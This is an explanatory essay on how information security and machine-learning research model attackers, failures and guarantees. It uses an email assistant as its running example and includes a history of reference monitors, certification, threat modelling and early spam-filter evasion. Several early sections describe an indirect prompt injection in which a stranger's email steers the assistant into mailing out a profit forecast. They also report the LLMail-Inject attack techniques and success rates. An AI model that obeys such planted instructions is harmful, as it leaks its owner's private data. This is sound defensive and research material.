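# How machine learning and information security came to model threats differently

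## What do the two fields mean by an attacker, a failure and a guarantee?

Information security is the study and practice of protecting computer systems and their data from people who try to misuse them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. Logging in to a model's server with a stolen password therefore falls under information security alone.

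The two fields now study many of the same products, chiefly programs in which a language model reads text from outside and then takes actions. They also share much of their vocabulary, but security engineers and machine learning researchers tend to mean different things by "attacker", "failure" and "guarantee", so they can read the same test result and disagree about whether a product is secure.

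A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. A large language model (LLM) takes a text, called the prompt, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) until it has produced a reply. By itself, an LLM produces only text. An LLM agent is a system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt, runs whichever tool the output names, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding".

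### A stranger writes to an email assistant

One example is an email assistant that can read incoming mail, search its owner's inbox and send messages from the owner's account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for agent developers, includes a nearly identical example called Email-Bot.

The owner asks for a summary of the day's new mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to look up the profit forecast in the inbox and send it to an address given in the message. The scaffolding copies the owner's request and the new messages into a single prompt, which the model continues. The stranger gains nothing if the model continues with a summary, but if it continues with a search and then a call to the sending tool, the scaffolding runs both and sends the forecast under the owner's name.

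The stranger's text is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction, and it is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the attack by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection, because a database engine can keep commands separate from values. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the earlier text, which includes both the owner's request and the stranger's email. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by labelling the email as data or training the model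 to give the owner's words priority, but David C doubts that such measures will ever rule it out.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. It often relies on tricks of wording similar to those in the email case, but the user is the attacker rather than the victim.

### Authority and obedience

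A security engineer who examines the assistant starts with its authority, asking what it can read, to whom it can write, and who decided that. The engineer then looks for a security policy, an explicit rule about which actions and information flows are permitted, such as "Nothing from the inbox goes to an outside address without the owner's approval." If such a policy existed, some component failed to enforce it. If it did not, the sending tool worked as its designers intended and the fault lies in the design.

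*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other institutions, is a fairly pure example of this view. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and assumes nothing about how the model will behave. The trusted computing base enforces the policy. It consists of the parts of the system that must work correctly for the policy to hold, including a reference monitor that checks every request against the policy. If the model tries to send the forecast a hundred times and the monitor blocks every attempt, then on this view there has been no security violation.

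David C uses an older security term, the confused deputy, which means a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Here the deputy is the assistant, which can open the owner's inbox when the stranger cannot. One remedy in the same post is to reduce the assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant processing a stranger's message would then be unable to send mail from the owner's account, because strangers have no right to do so.

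Meta's rougher rule is that, within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three powers: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The email assistant has all three. Removing any one of them stops the theft. The developer might let in mail from trusted senders only, keep the private inbox out of reach, or require the owner to approve each draft. Each choice makes the assistant less convenient, and owners may click "approve" without reading. None of these choices makes the model better at recognising a hostile email.

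A machine learning researcher is more likely to begin by collecting thousands of hostile emails to find out how often the model obeys the planted text and how to lower that rate. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale by inviting the public to attack a simulated email assistant. In each attempt, a participant wrote an email and a simulated user made a fixed request, such as a summary of the ten latest messages. The attack succeeded if the email reached the model, got past any defences and caused the model to call the sending tool with the right address and content. At the hardest level, the content had to be a profit forecast from another email in the inbox. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct prompts. Some of the winning emails used technical tricks, such as markers that imitate the start of a new user's turn. Another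 was a chatty note from "Nate" that asked for a forgotten confirmation email and promised pizza and beer.

The results are rates. When the team replayed attacks from the challenge on other models, the attack success rate, here the share of attacks that worked, was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 32% for Meta SecAlign, a model trained by its developers to resist prompt injection. Among the defences, text classifiers caught between 60% and 68% of the attacks, while a second language model acting as a judge caught 99.4%. These figures help a buyer choose between two models or two filters, and the engineer's questions about policy do not help much with that choice. The figures are also useful where nobody can write the policy in advance. For example, the owner may have a good reason to send the forecast to an outside accountant, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that turning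 such shifting, plain-language wishes into enforceable rules is an open research problem.

### The attacker

In a security engineer's threat model, the attacker is a person who has goals and must spend resources to reach them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes threat modelling as working out who might want to abuse a system, what they are capable of and how they would do it. Perfect security is rarely available, so the usual aim is to make an attack take more money and effort than it is worth. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a competitor who wants one particular forecast, a gang that sends the same text to a million inboxes, or a colleague whose mail counts as trusted. A filter on unknown senders would hinder the first two but not the colleague.

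Machine learning research has more often modelled the attacker as a bounded search over inputs. In the version that Evtimov and colleagues call standard, the attacker searches for an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output, and the altered input must stay within a fixed distance of the original. This attacker has no motive and loses nothing when an attempt fails. It also never exceeds the limit, for example by replacing the whole picture, which Evtimov and colleagues thought a more likely attack on real products than the subtle changes in most papers. The simplification does make results comparable, because every laboratory tests against the same attacker.

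The email challenge falls between these two pictures. Its attackers were people who competed for prize money and knew how the defences worked, but the organisers did not penalise failed attempts. In the deployed products that Evtimov and colleagues examined, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even with full knowledge of the system, and the team suggested that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A success rate from a test that allows retries without penalty leaves out any protection such a lockout would add. That omission matters a good deal when the attacker is the competitor with one target, and less when it is the gang with a million. Abdelnabi and colleagues do report one measure of attacker effort that a security engineer would recognise. Getting past the judge model took five to six times as many attempts as getting past the text classifiers.

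### The failure

Information security classifies failures by what the system's owner loses. The owner loses confidentiality when someone learns something they had no right to know, integrity when someone alters data or interferes with how the system works without permission, and availability when legitimate users cannot use the system. The stolen forecast is a loss of confidentiality. It would be a loss of availability if a planted text set the assistant an endless task, so that the summary never arrived.

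In machine learning research, the failure is typically a wrong or harmful output. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues applies the security term "integrity" to this kind of failure. It defines an integrity violation as forcing an AI system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker.

The definition of a failure can change the count by a factor of about ten. In the data from the email challenge, about 29,000 distinct prompts triggered the sending tool, whether or not a defence detected them, but only about 3,000 also evaded the defences and got a message out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, likewise distinguishes an attempted action from its completed impact. The number of attempts is still useful to engineers because it indicates how much depends on the filters.

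The security definition can be the stricter one. Some critics dismiss jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they produce is naive and impractical. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) reply in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that, from a security perspective, refusal is a property the system is supposed to have, so an attacker who can remove it has broken the system, however poor the advice. A policy on actions can also miss failures. Suppose the stranger's email makes the assistant describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine in its summary. No message leaves the account and the assistant exceeds no permission, yet the owner may pay. A monitor on the sending tool would not detect this failure, though a researcher who checks outputs would notice it.

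### The guarantee

Assurance means the grounds for believing that a system meets its security requirements. Security engineers prefer to base it on an argument about the system's design when they can. If the monitor checks every outgoing message, nothing can bypass or alter the monitor, and the policy forbids outside addresses, then no email can carry the forecast to an outside address, whatever its wording. This conclusion covers even emails that nobody has thought of yet, but it holds only if the premises are true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists these premises as a correct policy, a trusted computing base without faults, and checks on every relevant action. Much ordinary security work falls well short of this standard and only makes attacks harder.

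A measured attack success rate requires no assumptions about the design, but it covers only the attacks tested. Meta SecAlign's rate was below 5% on earlier benchmarks, whose attacks mostly followed fixed templates, but 32% on emails that people had written. Abdelnabi and colleagues later used patterns from successful emails to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

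The significance of a 2% failure rate, or ten emails in 500, depends on who is sending them. The owner could plan around that rate if the bad inputs turned up by chance, but an attacker who learns which ten texts work will send those ten. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger every time. For the same reason, they observe, a single attack designed around a particular defence is often enough to discredit it. Many machine learning researchers accept this reasoning. Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a model against the worst input that a search can find, and for some models there are mathematical proofs that no change within the permitted distance will alter the output.

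All these contrasts are tendencies, and there is little direct evidence for them. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) write that security professionals think of data in terms of access and authorisation, while machine learning professionals think of it as a resource to analyse, but this is a premise of their study, not a finding. Of the 12 professionals they surveyed, nine had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both. Some researchers have always worked across both fields. The 2020 team of Evtimov and colleagues combined machine learning theory with systems security, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* was written by a group that includes specialists in adversarial machine learning and in operating systems.

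### Security and safety

Both fields assume an attacker, but safety also covers harm without one. If the owner asks the assistant to send the forecast to Anna and it picks the wrong Anna, that is a safety failure, whereas the stranger's email is a security matter. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the line at intent and compares two ways of protecting a message in transit. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, reveals accidental damage. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

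Qi and colleagues instead put more weight on where the harm falls. They use "safety" for protecting the world from the system and "security" for protecting the system from malicious outsiders. By that test, if a stranger hijacks an assistant to send fraudulent messages to its owner's friends, a security failure has led to a safety failure. Some writers use "safety" for everything, including deliberate misuse, and Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security.

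Official usage is changing too. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues excluded from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures without an adversary. In January 2026 NIST issued a request for information that includes, among the security risks of agents, a model that nobody has tampered with but that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability by pursuing the wrong objective. A monitor on the assistant's outgoing mail would hold back the forecast whether a stranger had asked for it or the assistant had mistakenly addressed it to an Anna at another company.

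## How did information security learn to model threats?

The idea of a monitor that checks every request, whatever prompted it, dates from 1972 and came from the US military's need to secure shared computers. Until the mid-1960s, a computer that held secrets usually ran one job at a time in a guarded room, and everyone who entered had the right clearance. Time-sharing ended that arrangement by dividing a processor's time among many people at distant terminals and keeping their programs and data in the same memory. Only the operating system then prevented a user with no clearance from reading the data of a user with top-secret clearance.

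### Accidents and malicious users

In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, separated accidental disclosure, such as a hardware fault that mixes two users' files, from deliberate penetration. Some of the attacks he considered were intricate. An intruder with a terminal wired illegally into the line could intercept a user's sign-off message, cancel it and continue the session in that user's name. A programmer could leave a trap door, a hidden entry point that bypasses the access controls. But Ware thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, meaning a loophole that no designer had foreseen. Operating systems had already grown too large for anyone to test every combination of conditions.

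Two years later a panel working for the Air Force complained that Ware's criteria were necessary for a secure system but not sufficient. Anderson (1972) wrote up the panel's work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* and centred it on one attacker, the malicious user. This person has a legitimate account, can write and run programs, and uses that ability to take control of the operating system. The Air Force's existing answer was to clear every user for the most secret file on the machine, which removed the threat only by definition. It was also expensive, and the panel guessed that real protection between users might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20% to 40%.

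Commercial operating systems were little help, because their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident. Anderson found that products with some protection against accidents, such as badly written programs, had virtually none against deliberate attack. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, likewise gave little credit to safeguards that prevent mistakes but that a user can bypass on purpose.

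### The reference monitor

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. The designer draws up a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program. Each cell lists what the user or program in that row may do, such as read, write or execute. The monitor looks up the relevant cell before every access. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

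- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a system in military use failed the three requirements. GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, relied on a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, to read a file or print, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off. Some accesses therefore escaped the monitor. The supervisor itself could not serve as the monitor either. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far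 too many for a complete analysis, and test teams had broken into it several times, which showed that it could be tampered with. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the three requirements as a checklist more than fifty years later.

The panel called the software part of such a mechanism a security kernel. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had managed the study, became the idea's best-known advocate. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, compared the kernel with an encryption device. Just as encrypting a message makes it unnecessary to guard the whole wire, having a kernel control every access to memory makes it unnecessary to trust the rest of the software, even if it contains bugs or trap doors.

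The concept assumes that the system has already identified each user correctly, that guards protect the machine, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. It also assumes that the people who write the kernel are honest, so Anderson wanted cleared staff to write it in a secure environment.

### Penetrate and patch

A cheaper approach was to have a team try to break in, fix whatever it found and then declare the system secure. Schell took part in several of these "tiger team" exercises, and in every one the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held sensitive procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. Multics, a time-sharing system designed partly for security, had the best design of any system Schell's team encountered, but a user could still change a request after the system had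 checked it and before it was executed. The team also planted a trap door of fewer than ten instructions in the master copy of Multics held by Honeywell, the manufacturer. Honeywell distributed the trap door to every Multics installation and could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

Honeywell then built a new Multics computer that corrected all the reported flaws. The team broke into it too, through a hole that the corrections had opened. Schell thought this was unsurprising, because holes usually come from oversights in a hard design problem, and the fixes are likely to contain oversights too. New teams tend to find holes that earlier teams missed, and a real attacker will bring new people, who can practise on another copy of the same machine. The designer has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Anderson thought that if a team fails to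 break in, the security of the system remains unknown.

These cases come from an advocate whose kernel programme the Air Force had recently cancelled, and they cover only tests that Schell joined. Later evidence is slightly more favourable to patching. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of security fixes to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit its code unusually closely. Flaws present from the start of the period were reported less often over time, but they still made up 62% of all reported flaws, and their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. Patching can therefore make a system safer, slowly, but it offers little protection against an attacker who already knows of an unreported flaw. Most of the industry settled on patching anyway, and since 1999 the public list Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has assigned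 identifiers to known flaws.

### Design principles and the price of an attack

Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement. A tester can confirm that a payroll program prints the right amounts, but a system is secure only if nobody can do anything unauthorised by any route, including routes that nobody has thought of. Since no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, the two offered eight principles for reducing their number and seriousness:

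- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small, because ordinary use never exposes a hole that only an attacker would look for.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it. Users soon report a mistaken refusal, but a mistaken grant can go unnoticed for years.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on secret keys, not on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
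- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, held by different people or programs.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the permissions that the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise what all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly by habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples, while simplicity and complete mediation had failed to thrive. This is a problem for the reference monitor, because Anderson mainly asked for a small mechanism that mediates everything.

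Another principle, the work factor, came from physical security. It compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Whether a four-letter password is adequate, for example, depends on who is guessing. It has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, whereas a computer that tests a million guesses per second needs less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the calculation would carry over to most computer protection, because attackers usually get in through a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to find one. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observed that early research on evading machine learning models had accounted for the attacker's effort but that most recent work had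 not, probably because researchers can alter an image almost instantly.

### Certified systems

Few buyers could analyse an operating system themselves, so the US government began to grade products for them. Its criteria, first issued in 1983 and revised as *DoD Standard 5200.28* in 1985, were known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. They sorted systems into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. A higher grade required stronger controls and better evidence that they worked. For the top grade, A1, a developer had to supply a formal model of the security policy and a formally verified design. The Orange Book also made "trusted computing base" a standard term.

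Multics was the main worked example for grade B2 and received that grade in 1985. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that Honeywell at first declined to improve Multics's security, saying it was already good enough, and later issued a press release falsely stating that the Air Force had certified it. They write that the improvements worked better on Multics than elsewhere because Honeywell shipped them to every customer, so anyone who wrote applications for Multics had to make their software run under the new controls. Other manufacturers sold secure versions as optional extras, and many application developers never learned that the options existed. Karger and Schell concluded that the ordinary products of 2002 were less secure than the Multics of the 1970s.

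Some doubt that the highly graded systems were as good as their builders believed. At a conference in 2013, Schell said that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software. Richard Smith, who was on the same panel, replied in Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013) that such software was merely too hard to patch, and that its owners protected it with physical security and procedures. Better evidence for the kernel idea came in 2009, when Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

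The Orange Book rules also reflected the military's priority, which was secrecy. Under the policy behind them, a program may not read files above its own classification or write to files below it, so secrets cannot flow downwards. The basic policy does not stop a program with low clearance from overwriting a top-secret file. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses mostly worry more about data being altered than about it being disclosed. A bank wants to keep its accounts secret, but it is more afraid of fraud, which could still happen under a perfectly enforced secrecy policy. Banks have therefore long relied on rules such as requiring two employees to complete a payment.

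The Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book on 24 October 2002, according to the Wikipedia article *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Its replacement, the Common Criteria, was a more flexible international standard from the 1990s. A vendor or a group of buyers writes down what a product should resist and under what assumptions, and a laboratory checks the product against that document at one of seven levels. At a higher level, the laboratory examines the same claims more thoroughly, and whoever writes the document can still exclude difficult attackers through its assumptions.

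Windows 2000 is the standard example. It received its level-four certificate in the month the Orange Book lapsed, against a profile written for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in one of its network services. This did not refute the certificate, which had never promised protection from determined attackers, but a buyer who looked only at the level could easily have missed that. A failure in 2017 was harder to excuse because it involved certified smart-card chips, whose whole purpose was to resist attack. Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed that a code library in these Infineon chips generated encryption keys whose private half an outsider could work out from the public half. The evaluators had missed this mathematical weakness in a central function of the chips. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the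 affected chips.

### An attacker who controls the network

Anderson had left communication lines out of the reference monitor. Cryptographers studied that part of the problem using a different model of the attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao defined in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Their attacker can read, block, alter and send any message on the network, and can take part as an ordinary user. Its only limit is that it cannot break the encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message, but only the intended recipient can decrypt it.

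A simple exchange can fail even with perfect encryption. Suppose Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and writes her name on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for the person named there and sending it back. An attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with another and forwards it, and Bob returns the secret in a form that the attacker can open. Alice can prevent this by putting her name inside the encrypted part. But if she also encrypts the secret once more before adding her name, and Bob answers in the same format, the exchange becomes insecure again. The attacker can submit Alice's whole message to Bob as if it were a new secret. Bob's answer removes the layer of encryption around her name, and the attacker attaches a different name to what is left and sends it to Bob again.

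The definition is useful because it gives an analyst or a program a precise set of moves to search. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack of this type on a protocol that Roger Needham and the same Michael Schroeder had published 17 years earlier.

Cryptographers usually use a reduction to argue that the encryption itself is hard to break. They show how to convert any successful attack into a solution of a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. In his scheme, the recipient multiplies two large primes to get a number *n*, publishes *n* and keeps the primes secret. To encrypt a message, a sender squares it and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. Decrypting it requires finding a square root in this arithmetic of remainders, which is easy for anyone who has the primes.

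Now suppose that an attacker has some method, of any kind, for finding these roots without the primes. An opponent who wants to factor *n* can use that method as follows, with *n* = 77 as a toy case:

1. Pick a number at random, say 10, and square it. The remainder of 100 after division by 77 is 23.
2. Give only the 23 to the attacker and ask for a root. There are four, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the attacker cannot tell which one the opponent picked.
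3. If the answer is 10 or 67 (which is 77 − 10), start again. That happens half the time.
4. If the answer is 45, subtract to get 45 − 10 = 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the primes. An answer of 32 gives 22 and then the other prime, 11.

An attacker who can find roots for a share ε of such values could therefore factor *n* after about 2/ε tries on average. If nobody can factor *n* in a reasonable time, no such attacker exists. The argument covers every technique, including those nobody has invented yet, much as the argument for the reference monitor does.

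Rabin's proof also depends heavily on its stated attacker, who sees only *n* and encrypted messages. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt chosen values and reveal the results can run the four steps above, with the owner supplying the roots, and soon find the primes. Cryptographers have since made that ability part of their standard attacker. They took longer to notice other abilities. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to decrypt can reveal the key, which no proof about the mathematics had covered.

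### Routine threat modelling

Few software companies could afford proofs or A1 evaluations. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote a memo at Microsoft, *The Threats to Our Products*, with a method for ordinary developers. In the form that later became common, a team draws a diagram of the product's parts and the data that moves between them, and marks each place where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. It then goes round the diagram asking which of six kinds of threat could occur. Their initials spell STRIDE. For the email assistant that a stranger tries to exploit, a first pass might look like this:

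| Kind of threat | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes under the name of the owner's accountant |
| Tampering | Someone edits a stored message before the assistant reads it |
| Repudiation | The owner denies having approved a message, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | The profit forecast reaches an outside address |
| Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the assistant's daily quota |
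| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's text puts the owner's right to send mail to use |

A developer with no security training can fill in such a table in an afternoon, which is its main advantage. But the six entries look equally important, and the table doesn't show who would be likely to attempt any of them.

Forms of this kind also tend to turn into paperwork. Microsoft made threat modelling a compulsory part of its development process in 2004. In 2020 a group of practitioners declared in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* that they valued finding and fixing design problems over "checkbox compliance". The manifesto is evidence that the complaint is common, but it doesn't measure how often the complaint is justified. The complaint is also old. Schell described a command system whose supporters promised that it would be secure because the contract required it; the tiger team found flaws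 too deep to repair. Schell also suspected that when staff had to read through large volumes of computer output for stray secrets, the real purpose was to shift blame from the designers to them, though they had little chance of spotting anything.

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees*, published in December 1999, brought the attacker's costs back into threat modeling. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then splits each of those into smaller steps. If the attacker can choose between alternatives, the cost is that of the cheapest one. If the attacker has to complete several steps, the cost is their total.

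In the email assistant example, suppose the attacker wants to obtain the forecast and has two routes. (All figures here are invented.) Phishing the owner, which means tricking the owner into giving up a password, costs 200. Planting an email costs 10 to find out what the assistant reads and 50 to write a text that the model obeys, for a total of 60, so the attacker plants the email. The developer then adds a confirmation step, and getting the owner to approve the message costs the attacker another 300. The planted email now costs 360, which makes phishing the cheaper route.

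| Defence | Planted email | Phishing | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Confirmation step | 360 | 200 | 200 |
| Login key that makes phishing cost 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Both | 360 | 1,000 | 360 |

The confirmation step made one route 300 more expensive but raised the cost of the cheapest attack by only 140. The login key doesn't raise that cost by itself, but it adds 160 once the confirmation step is in place. Whether these defenses are enough depends on how much the forecast is worth to the attacker. The confirmation step alone should deter a rational thief if the forecast is worth 150, but nothing in the table will if it is worth 5,000.

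A tree can also include the success rates that machine learning researchers measure. If each attempt at a planted text costs 5 and one in ten works, the expected cost of a working text is 50. If better training halves the success rate, that cost doubles to 100 and the whole route costs 110, still much less than phishing. Phishing would become cheaper only if the success rate fell below about 2.6% (10 + 5/0.026 is roughly 200). This assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody locks the attacker out after a few failures.

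The numbers in a real tree are mostly guesses, and any route the analyst overlooks is missing from it. The tree above also fits a thief with one target better than a gang with a million, because the gang can pay 50 once for a text and use it on every target.

Economists also modeled the defender's spending. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect something when each extra unit of spending reduces the risk by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If a forecast is worth 100,000 and there is a 10% chance of theft, the expected loss is 10,000 and the company should spend at most about 3,700. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the limit does not hold for some other plausible curves.

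Calculations like these assume that whoever pays for the protection also suffers the loss. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (no connection with the 1972 report), argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that many security failures happen because these are different parties. His best-known example was disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the burden of proof in practice fell on the customer, so banks could dismiss complaints and grew careless. By Anderson's account, American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud.

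## How did machine learning research define its attacker?

The attackers in early research on machine learning were spammers, who had costs and profits like the thief in an attack tree. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender who rewrites messages to get past it. About ten years later, image recognition researchers arrived at a different attacker, who makes tiny changes to a picture for no stated reason. Most later work on defences adopted this version.

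### Spam filters

Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter. It scores each word by how much more often it turns up in spam than in legitimate mail, adds the scores together and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate mail. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gained 20 units for each delivered message and lost 1 unit for each added word. The spammer would therefore add as many as 20 words to get a message through, and give up on a message that needed more.

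The test messages came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 pieces of spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 of these before the spammer made any changes and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that expects a rational spammer. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this text, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 of the 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

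These results depend on the assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt. In repeated play, the two sides' strategies could cycle. The filter began to associate words that spammers had just used with spam, so spammers dropped them. Once the filter no longer associated those words with spam, spammers used them again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know the filter perfectly. They assumed instead that the spammer has a test account behind the filter and can see which messages arrive. The search starts with two messages, an ideal sales pitch that the filter blocks and another message that it lets through. The spammer treats the second message as a heavily edited version of the pitch and repeatedly tries to undo an edit, or to replace two edits with one, keeping each change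 if the filter still lets the message through. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up word scores, this search ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of edits.

They tried it on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the successful searches came within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 119,000 test messages against one type of filter and 261,000 against another. Shorter word lists cut this to between 9,000 and 25,000. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) later extended the method to a wider family of classifiers and showed that an attacker does not need to reconstruct the whole classifier to evade it with a small change to the input.

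The number of test messages is a work factor, which Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted anyone could estimate for most computer protection. An estimate was possible here because the spammer was probing a known type of rule rather than looking for an unknown programming error.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems of every kind, and over the next few years the same group, joined by Ling Huang, refined the scheme. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a survey from 2018, built on it to describe an attacker in four parts:

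- **Goal.** An attacker may want spam to get through while the filter otherwise works normally (a violation of integrity), or may want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless (availability). A third possible goal is to extract private information about the model or its users. The attacker may also want one particular wrong label, or be content with any.
- **Knowledge.** This covers the training data, the features that the model examines, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.
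- **Capability.** Some attackers can alter the training data, which is called poisoning. Others can alter only the inputs to a finished model, which is called evasion. The application limits the changes too, since malware has to run after the attacker has disguised it.
- **Strategy.** Of all the changes within the attacker's capability, the attacker picks the one that best serves the goal, given what the attacker knows.

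An attacker with white-box access knows everything on the knowledge list, like the spammer of 2004. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the answers, roughly like the spammer with a test account. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels and was trained on pictures of animals. That person can train a substitute model on similar pictures, use full access to the substitute to develop attacks, and try them on the real target, where they often work too.

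Researchers have mostly tested defences against attackers with white-box access, because this is the worst case and fits the principle of open design. But open design still lets the defender keep a key secret. A white-box attacker knows the trained parameters as well as the design, so the defender has no secret equivalent to a key.

### A puzzle about neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, with no attacker in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network relabel it, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly. The changes were almost invisible. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training pictures. These results posed a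 puzzle about generalisation, the ability to handle inputs that were not in the training data. The networks did well on new photographs but failed on altered copies that looked identical.

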